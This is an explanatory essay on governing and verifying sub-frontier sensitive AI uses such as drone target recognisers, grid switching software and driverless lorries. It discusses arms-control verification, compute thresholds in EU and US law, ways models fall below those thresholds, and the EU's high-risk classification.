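# Governing Sensitive AI Applications Below the Frontier, and Why They Are Harder to Verify Than Large Training Runs

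## What is being governed, and what it means to verify it

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, technical standards, contracts and agreements between states. Much of it concerns the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The debate about risk has focused on these models because they account for most of the recent rapid gains in capability, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check one another's promises about AI. Developers create such a model in a frontier training run, which uses thousands of specialised chips for months.

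Many AI systems that could kill someone or black out a city are far smaller than frontier models. A sub-frontier sensitive application is a use of AI that can do serious harm because of where it is deployed, even though its model is too small to trigger the rules on frontier training or the rule in question concerns use rather than training. "Below the frontier" describes the scale of the model or its deployment, not the harm it can do. An image classifier that mistakes a bus for a lorry does little harm when sorting holiday photos, but the same mistake in a weapon can kill everyone on the bus.

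### Three applications

A target recogniser on board a small military drone is one such application. A camera feeds pictures to a chip, and a neural network on that chip marks whatever looks like a tank or an artillery piece. The result may go to a human pilot, who decides whether to fire, or straight to the flight controls and the warhead. In the second case the drone is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

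Staff in an electricity control room open and close circuit breakers remotely, to take a line out of service for repairs or to route power around a fault. Software can recommend the next switching step for an engineer to carry out, or it can send the command itself. A wrong step can overload neighbouring lines and spread an outage, or put voltage on a line where a crew is working. The model may be a small one that the grid company trained on its own network's history, or a rented frontier model in a distant data centre. A duty on the grid company to supervise switching applies in both cases, which is why the definition above depends on the rule as well as on the model's size.

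A driverless lorry, like the drone, runs its models on board because it cannot wait for a distant server when the car ahead brakes. Its software steers and brakes using data from cameras, radar and laser sensors. A loaded lorry can weigh forty tonnes, and if an operator runs the same software on a whole fleet, every lorry has the same software faults.

### From training to use

A machine-learning model is a very large set of numbers, together with the code that applies them to an input. In training, developers run examples through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the ones they want, and adjust the numbers slightly to shrink the gap. They repeat this many millions of times. Fine-tuning continues the process on a finished model with a smaller, more specific set of examples. Inference is running the model to get outputs, such as a label for a new picture, and it normally leaves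 the numbers unchanged. Harack and colleagues use the same three phases but call the division approximate, partly because recent "reasoning" models need far more computation at inference than earlier models did.

The phases differ greatly in how much evidence they leave. Harack and colleagues estimate that the largest models of their day took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create, along with large amounts of energy and floor space. Once a developer has published such a model, other people can make small changes to it and run it on consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. A drone maker might download a published image model, fine-tune it on photographs of armoured vehicles, and copy the result onto every aircraft it sells. The original developers may have trained the model years earlier, in another country, with no weapon in mind.

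A rule can apply to the making of a model, to a device that contains it, or to its use. The rules in this table are illustrations, not existing law.

| Application | Rule on the making | Rule on the device | Rule on the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target recogniser on a drone | No training on images of people | No connection from the recogniser to the weapon release | A named officer approves each attack |
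| Switching system in a control room | The developer tests the model on simulated faults before delivery | The software can display advice but cannot command a breaker | An engineer confirms every step during a storm |
| Driverless lorry | The developer keeps a record of the training data | The lorry stops safely if a sensor fails | The operator runs it only on listed motorways |

What an inspector has to examine depends on whether a rule applies to the making of a model, to devices, or to use. Evidence about the making of a model is held by its developer, often in a few buildings, and it exists before anyone has copied the model. Compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply, are rules of this first kind. Under a rule on devices, the inspector has to check thousands of separate objects, whose owners can load different software after the inspection.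 Under a rule on use, there may be nothing to find until somebody breaks the rule, and the evidence then concerns what happened in one place over a few minutes.

Harack and colleagues prefer rules on the early stages, meaning chips and the creation of models, to rules on particular effects. They argue that nobody yet knows how powerful AI will be in war or in the economy, so an agreement on the early stages will suit more of the possible futures. This is a good argument for the largest models, but it is much weaker for the three applications here, because many people could make the models cheaply and the danger comes from what they then connect them to. Harack and colleagues also concede that small models are much harder to govern than large ones.

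### What counts as verification

In arms control, verification means finding out whether the other side is complying with an agreement. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the United Nations definition of verification as "the collection, collation and analysis of information" to judge "whether a party is complying with its obligations". The definition comes from a report by a panel of government experts, published by the United Nations (2007). The panel said that verification should detect breaches, deter parties from attempting them, and build confidence among the parties that comply.

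Computer scientists use "verification" differently, to mean analysing whether software behaves as its specification requires, at its strictest by mathematical proof. An engineer might prove that a switching program can never energise a line that the maintenance crew has marked as off limits, but this does not show that the control room is running the same program. An inspector might confirm that the installed program is exactly the one the company declared without learning whether it works. Regulators of lorries and grids will often want both kinds of assurance. From here on, "verification" without qualification means the arms control sense.

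Verification ends in a judgement that is seldom purely technical. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the United States Congress, divides verification into five parts. The text of the agreement sets out what each side may do. Monitoring gathers data, and analysis sorts and compares them. Political leaders decide whether the facts amount to a breach in the evaluation, and what to do about it in the resolution. Woolf calls the evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because some facts will stay uncertain and the text will not cover every case.

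A poorly drafted agreement can be impossible to verify even with good monitoring. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads at the end of 2012, but they never agreed on what counted as one. Woolf writes that each side declared its own total and neither could confirm the other's, even with satellites and inspections under an older treaty. A ban on "autonomous" drones that didn't define the word would have the same problem.

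Even with a clear text, some claims are far easier to check than others. Ola Dahlman, a specialist in monitoring nuclear tests, writes in *Arms control verification* (2010), a collection from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that inspectors can fairly readily establish whether a declaration is correct. They go to the declared site and count. Establishing that the declaration is complete, with nothing hidden elsewhere, is much harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency had to widen its inspections after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, because its routine access covered only certain points at declared facilities. Similarly, an army could show an inspector 500 drones with a human in control of each, but it would find it much harder to show that it has no others.

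### How much certainty is enough

No agreement is perfectly verifiable, so governments have had to say how much doubt they can accept. The best-known answer comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, who testified in the 1988 Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Nitze said that if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

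American officials in the 1970s had already used much the same test to call a treaty "adequately verifiable." The Reagan administration thought that too lax, because a rival free to commit small violations could gain politically even if it gained nothing militarily. It demanded "effective" verification, which would catch smaller violations as well. Woolf observes that the two standards were quite similar in testimony on actual treaties. A study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, had already concluded from almost forty years of arms control that timely detection of militarily significant violations was the only standard that could sustain a workable system.

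Nitze's standard depends on significance and time, and both apply differently when the rule governs software. One drone running a forbidden program does not change the military balance, but ten thousand might. Building ten thousand missiles takes months or years, while an army that already owns the drones only has to copy a file to them. The warning time that made the standard workable for missiles could therefore shrink to very little.

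Checks that fall short of the standard can still be useful. General John Shalikashvili, who reviewed the nuclear test ban treaty for the American president in 2001, pointed out that a monitoring system also deters in the "gray area" where a would-be cheat cannot be sure of escaping detection. Mittelsteadt relies on this argument in proposing checks for AI, though a determined state could probably evade any of them.

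### A firm under the law and a rival under a treaty

Every check has two parties, which Harack and colleagues call the Prover, whose compliance is in question, and the Verifier, who does the checking. How hard verification is depends heavily on who fills these two roles.

A regulator checks firms under the law of its own country. Depending on the statute, its officers can enter the premises, demand documents, question staff and take a vehicle away for testing, and a firm that refuses them breaks the law. The regulator can also refuse to approve a driverless lorry until the maker agrees to keep certain records, and withdraw approval if the maker stops keeping them. A firm has no right to turn the regulator away to protect its trade secrets.

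A state that checks a rival has only the access that the rival has agreed to, plus whatever it can see from outside. Woolf notes that states run satellites, radar and electronic surveillance whether or not a treaty exists, whereas on-site inspections happen only under a treaty. Observation from outside provided most of the verification for missiles. It provides little for AI, because a satellite can photograph a drone or a data centre but not the program inside.

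States have struggled to agree on inspections and have been slow to use the inspection rights they have. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of the 1960s left out underground explosions partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections each would accept. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request short-notice inspections at any site, and the inspected state cannot refuse. Yet Dahlman notes that by 2010 no state had requested one, although some had voiced suspicions. The United Nations panel added that inspectors have to identify the right place, arrive before the evidence is gone, and get unimpeded access. Inspected states also fear that inspectors will learn more than whether they are complying, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. According to UNIDIR's *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), states normally negotiate inspection rights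 as part of a treaty, and new binding agreements are increasingly difficult to conclude.

The same drone can fall on both sides of this line. A defence ministry buying it can write into the contract that the manufacturer must hand over the target recogniser's source code, and can send its own engineers to read it. A neighbouring government may want the same information about the same drone, but it has no contract through which to demand it.

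Nitze's standard does not transfer to the domestic case either. A transport regulator cannot wait until violations become significant for the nation, because a single lorry with faulty brakes can kill a family. But it has remedies that no state has against a rival, such as fines, recalls and the courts.

### Committing to a record

A cryptographic hash function lets a company or state commit to the contents of a record without showing it to anyone, so that a regulator or rival state can later check whether it has been changed. The function turns any data into a short code, called a hash. According to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*, SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the data is a single byte or many gigabytes, and changing one bit of the data gives a radically different code. Mittelsteadt gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words produce a code of 64 characters. Nobody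 can feasibly recover the data from the code or find two sets of data with the same code; the American standards agency NIST lists both among the properties of an approved function in *Hash Functions*. If a control-room log for Tuesday reads "14:05, software advised opening breaker 12, engineer declined", the grid company can send the regulator the hash that evening and keep the log. After a blackout months later, the regulator can ask for the log, hash it again and compare the two codes, which will not match if someone has changed "declined" to "agreed". Because the regulator could work out a short log by hashing every likely entry, the company adds a long random number before hashing and reveals it later with the log. Players do the same in the coin toss by email that Jacobs and Daemen (2016) use to teach the method in *Computer Security*. The company can commit to a whole year of logs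 in this way, and the regulator can then pick a few days to see in full. As Harack and colleagues point out, a small disclosure then provides assurance about a much larger body of data. A match proves that the log is the one the company held on Tuesday evening, but not that the engineer actually declined.

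## Why large training runs can be monitored, and what compute thresholds leave out

A frontier training run is so large that it is hard to hide. Several American laws set their threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that training consists of. A chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second would need 2.5×10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years, to complete a run of that size. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 such chips working in parallel. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts.

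The chip speed and the power draw are assumptions, but the job would take an industrial quantity of chips even if each were twice as fast as assumed, at just under 15,000. Slower chips would raise the number. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the peak speed of Nvidia's A100, a leading chip when it came out in 2020, as 3.12×10^14 operations per second. The job would take 37,000 A100s running at their peak the whole time, or 74,000 at half their peak. The A100's successor, the H100, has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second and reaches the assumed speed at 40 per cent of its peak. As for power, a 40-megawatt site uses about 270 times as much electricity as the training of BLOOM, a language model published in 2022, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

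### What gives a run away

Chips are the easiest part of a run to track, because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm without leaving a trace, but a developer who needs 29,000 chips has to buy, ship and house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of hunting for secret data centres. Inspectors would first locate the existing chips, then watch them with cameras or have the chips report their location. This only works if smugglers can't divert many chips along the way.

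Power and cooling are harder to conceal than chips but less informative. Forty megawatts has to come from a grid connection or on-site generators, and nearly all of it leaves the building as heat, which infrared sensors can detect from a distance. But a data centre that simulates the climate or molecular motion also runs hot for weeks. Ansari notes that power readings alone are not enough to distinguish such work from AI training, and that no published study has measured how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm.

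The network gives a better clue, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange updates to the model's weights over very fast links, whereas a model answering questions in text sends out little data. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors use this difference to restrict training. They could let 128 chips communicate with one another at full speed but limit their link to the outside, so that the group could serve users but could hardly contribute to a large run. Combined measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity can also reveal what a cluster is doing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested such software on an operator who is trying to disguise the work.

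A run that lasts months also gives inspectors many chances to look, and a large staff has to know about it. The main threat to monitoring is distributed training, in which several sites work on one model over long-distance links. Six sites with about 5,000 chips each could share the run calculated above, though each would still draw about seven megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect a state breaking an agreement to do something like this, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

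A domestic regulator can use all of these clues more easily than a foreign state can. Cloud companies already record which customer used which chips and for how long, for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring now. A regulator can require cloud companies to hand over the records, but only within its own country. The records also don't cover chips that a developer or an army keeps on its own premises.

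### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how rival states could turn such evidence into a verification system. They consider rules on the models, data and code in any project that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. An inspecting party would have to confirm that a state's declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed and have the properties the agreement requires. It would also have to rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which would cover all of these tasks if fully built, so a state trying to cheat would have to get past all six.

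| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers whom the other side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
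| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help to estimate the total computing done, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work | Inspectors probably need a separate cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people are in on the violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well the accomplices lie |
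| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues based their proposals on published research and 18 interviews with experts, and many of the technologies they describe "have yet to be built or stress-tested". They expect that a determined state could evade the chip features, taps and sensors until research has advanced substantially. States could start using the other three layers with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well those would work against a government that controls its own staff.

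Other assessments of the timetable are no more encouraging. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For chips that count their own operations, for example, Ansari found no working prototype and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years to spread through the world's data centres. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board could not agree on whether hardware verification between states would work at all. Their estimates ranged from "total impossibility" to two years and tens of millions of dollars.

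### Data centres and weapons, now and in five years

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues published a table rating the prospects for several kinds of international agreement, both if states implemented them today and after five years of serious effort. They rated rules on data centre computation "No" today and "Yes" after five years, and rules on AI-enabled weapons "Very limited" today and "Limited" after five years.

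Weapons are slightly easier to verify than data centres today, but data centres have better prospects for verification, and this is the main difference between them. A data centre stays in one place, and its owner can let another state's engineers install monitoring hardware without showing them the models inside. Harack and colleagues would add a data centre that both states have verified, which could run checks on secret material and release only the result. Weapons move around, and armies are particularly unwilling to let a rival examine them.

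These ratings are specialists' judgements, not the results of trials. The "Yes" is still fairly cautious, because Harack and colleagues assumed that distributed training will work well and that better algorithms will let developers do much more with the same chips. But that rating depends on states spending the five years building and installing the equipment.

### The same calculation for an image detector

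Training a target recogniser for a drone leaves almost none of the evidence that a frontier run does. Suppose a small image detector performs 3×10^10 operations to process one picture. Its developer trains it with 300 passes over 118,000 pictures, the size of the training set in COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Processing a picture 35.4 million times takes about 10^18 operations. Working out how to adjust the model after each batch takes roughly another 2×10^18, for a total of about 3×10^18 FLOP.

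That is about thirty million times less than 10^26. One chip at the speed assumed above would finish in a little over two hours, though small models seldom use a large chip's full capacity, so the run may more realistically take most of a working day. The chip and its cooling draw less power than an electric kettle. The inputs are round figures for a small detector, but even if the true total were ten times higher, the frontier run would still be three million times larger.

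To catch this by monitoring computation, an inspector would have to watch every computer with a decent graphics card. Even that would not be enough, because a tank detector and a cow detector take the same number of operations.

### The thresholds in force

Legislators like training compute because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins. The table gives the main thresholds as of early December 2026.

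| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 for basic duties on general-purpose models, 10^25 for the strictest | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Signed 29 September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed December 2025 and later amended, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Enacted in 2026, in force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
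| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Issued 15 January 2025; the government announced its withdrawal within four months |

The European Union has the lowest thresholds and the widest powers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that developers of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must provide technical documentation and a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, they must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. The EU's AI Office can impose these stricter duties on the developer of a smaller model by naming the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August the European Commission has been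 able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

The three American state laws are very similar. They put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report safety incidents. New York has opened the portal where these companies must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois goes furthest, as the only one of the three to require yearly independent audits, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

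Even these laws depend largely on what developers declare. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to confirm a developer's compute figure or detect an undisclosed run. Within one country, a regulator's legal powers make up for much of this gap.

The thresholds cover few models, although the number is rising. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) put the number of publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30, and the number above 10^26 at two. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above the lower figure and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028. They also estimated that a threshold that rises with the frontier, always covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run, would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. Neither kind of threshold would cover the image detector.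 Its training used about 30,000 times less compute than the EU's lowest threshold, and a rising threshold would widen the gap every year.

California's law also excludes the detector because it applies only to a "foundation model", which has to be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A target recogniser would not qualify even if it were trained with 10^26 FLOP. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. The law would therefore not count one driverless lorry hitting a family car, or a lawful strike by an American military drone, as a catastrophe.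 The EU act also has a separate list of high-risk uses that applies to models of any size.

### Ways to stay beneath a threshold

The simplest way to stay below a compute threshold is to build a small model for one purpose. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's armed forces are using such models at scale. The models have millions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), making them about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer roughly a fourteenth as powerful as the H200, a leading data centre chip. Their other example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin created to train a detector that finds and targets the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

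The Ukrainian models support the argument more strongly than Zhousidun does. They are in use in a war, which shows that small models can matter militarily. Zhousidun is a dataset, and its existence does not show that anyone has put a detector trained on it in a missile. It does show that the effort goes into collecting and labeling pictures of particular ships, which export controls on chips do not prevent.

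More broadly, Gupta and Reddie think American policy rests on a "mirage", the belief that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much computing went into it. They argue that officials regulated compute because they could measure it, and never settled what harm they were trying to prevent. They think this also made the rules easy to bargain away. When the Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Framework, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy, not the weapons the rule was meant to hold back. In December 2025, the administration then allowed sales of H200-class chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

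They would prefer rules based on what a system can do, and propose regularly updated tests of abilities relevant to weapons. Such tests would cover models that compute thresholds miss, as long as testers can get hold of them. The tests would help much less with a rival's drone, because somebody has to hand over the model before anyone can test it. Their criticism is also stronger against export controls, which aimed to slow China's military modernisation, than against the American state laws. Those laws are concerned with AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escapes human control. Large general models are the most likely source of these dangers.

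The complaint is older than these laws. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024), while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, that its threshold in effect exempted the military uses of AI that were already killing people. They pointed to Gospel and Lavender, AI systems that Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, neither of which was a foundation model. They objected that the debate focused on hypothetical biological and chemical weapons and ignored surveillance and targeting, where a narrow model built for the task often works better than a general one. The Ukrainian drones support that last point. But *Mind the Gap* went too far in saying that thresholds "falsely correlate" compute with capability. Heim and Koessler show, from research on how models improve with scale, that general-purpose models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

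Developers can also make a model more capable by fine-tuning an existing one, which takes little compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, and at most about 14 per cent for the large models they knew of. Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main run can add as much ability as five to twenty times more training compute would. A developer could therefore stop at 10^25 FLOP, make improvements worth a tenfold increase, and end up with roughly the abilities of a model trained with 10^26. The EU and California both count fine-tuning towards the total, but this changes little because it adds so few operations. California's law also treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself used, or means to use, more than 10^26 FLOP, so a drone maker that briefly fine-tunes another company's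 model would fall far below the threshold.

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least five million dollars in compute. According to CSIS, legislators probably added the clause because of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had caused alarm in January 2025. They later removed the clause, and CSIS thinks they saw that a law naming one technique would miss small, dangerous models made in other ways.

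When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download its parameters. The developer may have crossed the compute threshold and met every duty, but a threshold on training does not apply to people who download the model, because they have not trained anything. The EU does place light transparency duties on companies that fine-tune a general-purpose model. These help the customers of companies that comply, but they do not restrain a foreign army that uses the model.

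A user can also get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which doesn't count as training. This matters little on a drone, where the chip is small and the target may be moving, but a control room has more time. Its software could propose a hundred switching plans, test each in a simulation of the grid and show the engineer the best one. This might make a modest model as useful as a much larger one that answers at once. To detect this, an inspector would have to monitor inference, which is a different task from monitoring a training run.

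### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who support thresholds, answer much of this by treating training compute as an "initial filter" for general-purpose models. They call it only a crude proxy for what a model can do, and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. Regulators would use the threshold to choose which models to examine, then use tests of each model to help decide what precautions it needs. Compute suits the first step because it is easy to calculate, a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets, and small firms, which could never afford to reach the threshold, avoid the paperwork. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be very risky and expect other rules to deal with them. In a full system of AI regulation, they write, most requirements should not depend on training compute.

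Politicians knew about the gap too. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered. The law he signed a year later includes a finding that models behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but only to keep them focused on the frontier, not to extend them to models behind it.

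Within a single country, a compute threshold can work well as a filter because approval rules and contracts can cover what it misses. Rival states may have no such rules between them. Compute appealed to arms control specialists because it is one of the few things about AI that one state might be able to check in another, but if the threshold doesn't cover drones, there may be no regulator to cover them either.

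Baker and colleagues address this situation but deliberately exclude small-scale computing. To include it, inspectors would have to intrude on modest computer clusters and even consumer hardware, which would give governments a great deal of power over ordinary users. Inspectors would also need much more precise instruments, because verification usually relies on samples and estimates whose error can hide a small violation. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP run, the missing 1 per cent would be enough to train about 300,000 of the image detectors described above.

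They concede that this choice has a drawback, since a frontier model may not have to run at large scale to be dangerous. Chip features and network taps might still track a small deployment if the model never leaves the monitored chips. Whistleblowers and power sensors probably would not, since a small deployment needs few people and little electricity. In *Part III* of a series on building guarantees into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a similar concession about a far more ambitious scheme, in which an international body would oversee chip production. Malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, which Aarne and Petrie accept because they expect the most powerful models to be the main danger to international security.

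The concession is larger for a treaty on weapons. Baker and colleagues hope to make several rules verifiable, including a limit on frontier models specialised for military purposes, but they also note that small-scale AI "may often suffice for narrow applications". An army could fully comply with such a limit and still put a target-recognition model on every drone it owns.

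## Telling sensitive uses from ordinary ones

A rule on target recognisers or switching software cannot rely on model size, so its drafters have to specify which uses it covers. They have four obvious options. A sector test covers every AI system in a listed field, such as defence or energy. A function test covers systems whose output controls something dangerous, such as a warhead or a circuit breaker. An effect test covers systems that could do serious harm, whatever they are connected to today. A user test covers every system that a certain kind of organisation uses, most often the armed forces.

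Three pairs of similar systems show where the tests go wrong. A farmer's drone and an army's drone may carry the same image detector, fine-tuned on pictures of diseased wheat for the farmer and of tanks for the army. An air force may use one program to forecast which aircraft will need repairs and another to plan its strikes. A grid company may use one model to forecast tomorrow's demand and another to operate its breakers.

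| System | Sector test (defence, energy) | Function test (controls a weapon or breaker) | Effect test (could do serious harm) | User test (armed forces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop monitoring | No | No | Depends on how easily it can be adapted | No |
| Target recognition | Yes | Only if connected to the weapon | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft maintenance forecasts | Yes | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Strike planning | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
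| Load forecasting | Yes | No | Arguable | No |
| Automatic switching | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The sector test is the easiest to apply, because everyone knows which companies supply electricity. But it treats a demand forecast the same as software that can black out a district, and it misses any field legislators forgot to list. The user test is just as crude, because it covers the air force's maintenance forecasts and would cover its payroll too. It also misses automatic switching, because grid companies are civilian, and a strike-planning program that belongs to a contractor or an armed group.

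The function test correctly separates the grid pair, and it separates the farmer's drone from one whose detector sets off the warhead. It fails on strike planning because an officer gives the order, not the planning program. But an officer with only a few seconds per target may approve whatever the program proposes.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) would solve this by covering systems that advise as well as those that decide. It proposes extra oversight for military systems that meet two conditions. First, machine learning must be necessary for the system to work and must bring risks of its own, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain. Second, a capability that depends on machine learning must contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice about lethal force,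 whether or not a human has the final say. These conditions cover strike planning but not the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the 1980s that homes in on radar signals in a simple and predictable way. They don't require full autonomy, which helps because governments in the Geneva weapons talks still disagree about how to define an autonomous weapon.

Once the test covers advice, though, it is hard to say what qualifies as advice. Strike planners need to know which aircraft will be fit to fly, and they may get this from the maintenance forecast. If the forecast contributes to the plan, the test covers the forecasting program, which it was supposed to leave out.

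### An effect test for weapons

Gupta and Reddie use a detailed effect test to define AI weaponisation as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to do physical, digital or psychological harm, to give one side an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", or to "materially facilitate" such effects. The word "capability" extends the definition to dangerous systems whose developers meant no harm. Facilitating means reducing the skill, time or resources that an attacker needs. The definition follows the logic of the law of armed conflict, which judges weapons largely by their effects and how armies use them. It does not depend on computing power, so it covers small targeting models like those in Ukraine.

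Gupta and Reddie would not consider a crop-monitoring model weaponised if it needed substantial retraining or a new architecture to recognise military targets, but they would if "low-resource modifications" were enough. They don't specify whether "substantial" refers to computing or data. Retraining a small detector takes little computing. The image detector in the earlier calculation took at most about a working day to train from scratch on one chip, and fine-tuning it on pictures of tanks would take less. If computing is the measure, nearly every crop detector could therefore count as a weapon, but far fewer would if the measure is data, because somebody has to collect and label the pictures, as with the Zhousidun dataset of warships.

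The "asymmetric advantage" clause is hard to apply to the air force pair. Gupta and Reddie intend it to cover only abilities that could plausibly change the outcome of a war, and to exclude routine commercial efficiencies. But their examples include logistics. If better maintenance forecasts raise the share of an air force's fighters ready to fly from 60 to 75 per cent, it can send up a quarter more aircraft without buying any. That may matter more than a slightly better strike plan. The forecasting program would then count as weaponised, perhaps along with the airline software it came from.

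Read literally, the definition also covers automatic switching and driverless lorries, since both have an immediate capability to cause physical harm, though neither is a weapon in normal use. Gupta and Reddie wrote it for national security policy and say they are not addressing civilian harms more broadly. The definition works best for deciding which systems should be tested before export. A safety regulator needs an effect test based on what happens when a system fails, rather than on what an enemy could do with it.

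### What the European Union counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act combines all four tests. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess. It also does so if the system's intended use is on a list that covers eight areas, including policing, employment and critical infrastructure. High-risk systems are legal, but they have to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

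The infrastructure entry covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, limit this to components that directly protect people or the infrastructure and are used by an organisation that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the entry a "narrow gateway". If two grid companies ran identical switching software and only one was designated, only that company would have a high-risk system.

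The Commission's examples put load forecasting outside the high-risk class. None of its electricity examples covers software that operates breakers by itself, but its high-risk examples include software that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights. By analogy, software that switches breakers automatically should be high-risk too.

The difficult cases lie between these two. The European Commission treats software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes software that detects such anomalies and warns the control room of a coming outage, after which an operator may switch loads to prevent it. Both programs analyze the same data and inform the same person. The Commission excludes the second because it is only one precaution among several and does not act by itself. Yet under the same guidelines,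 human involvement has no effect on whether a use is high-risk. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances because it considers their link to harm too indirect, though it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability and so disrupt supply.

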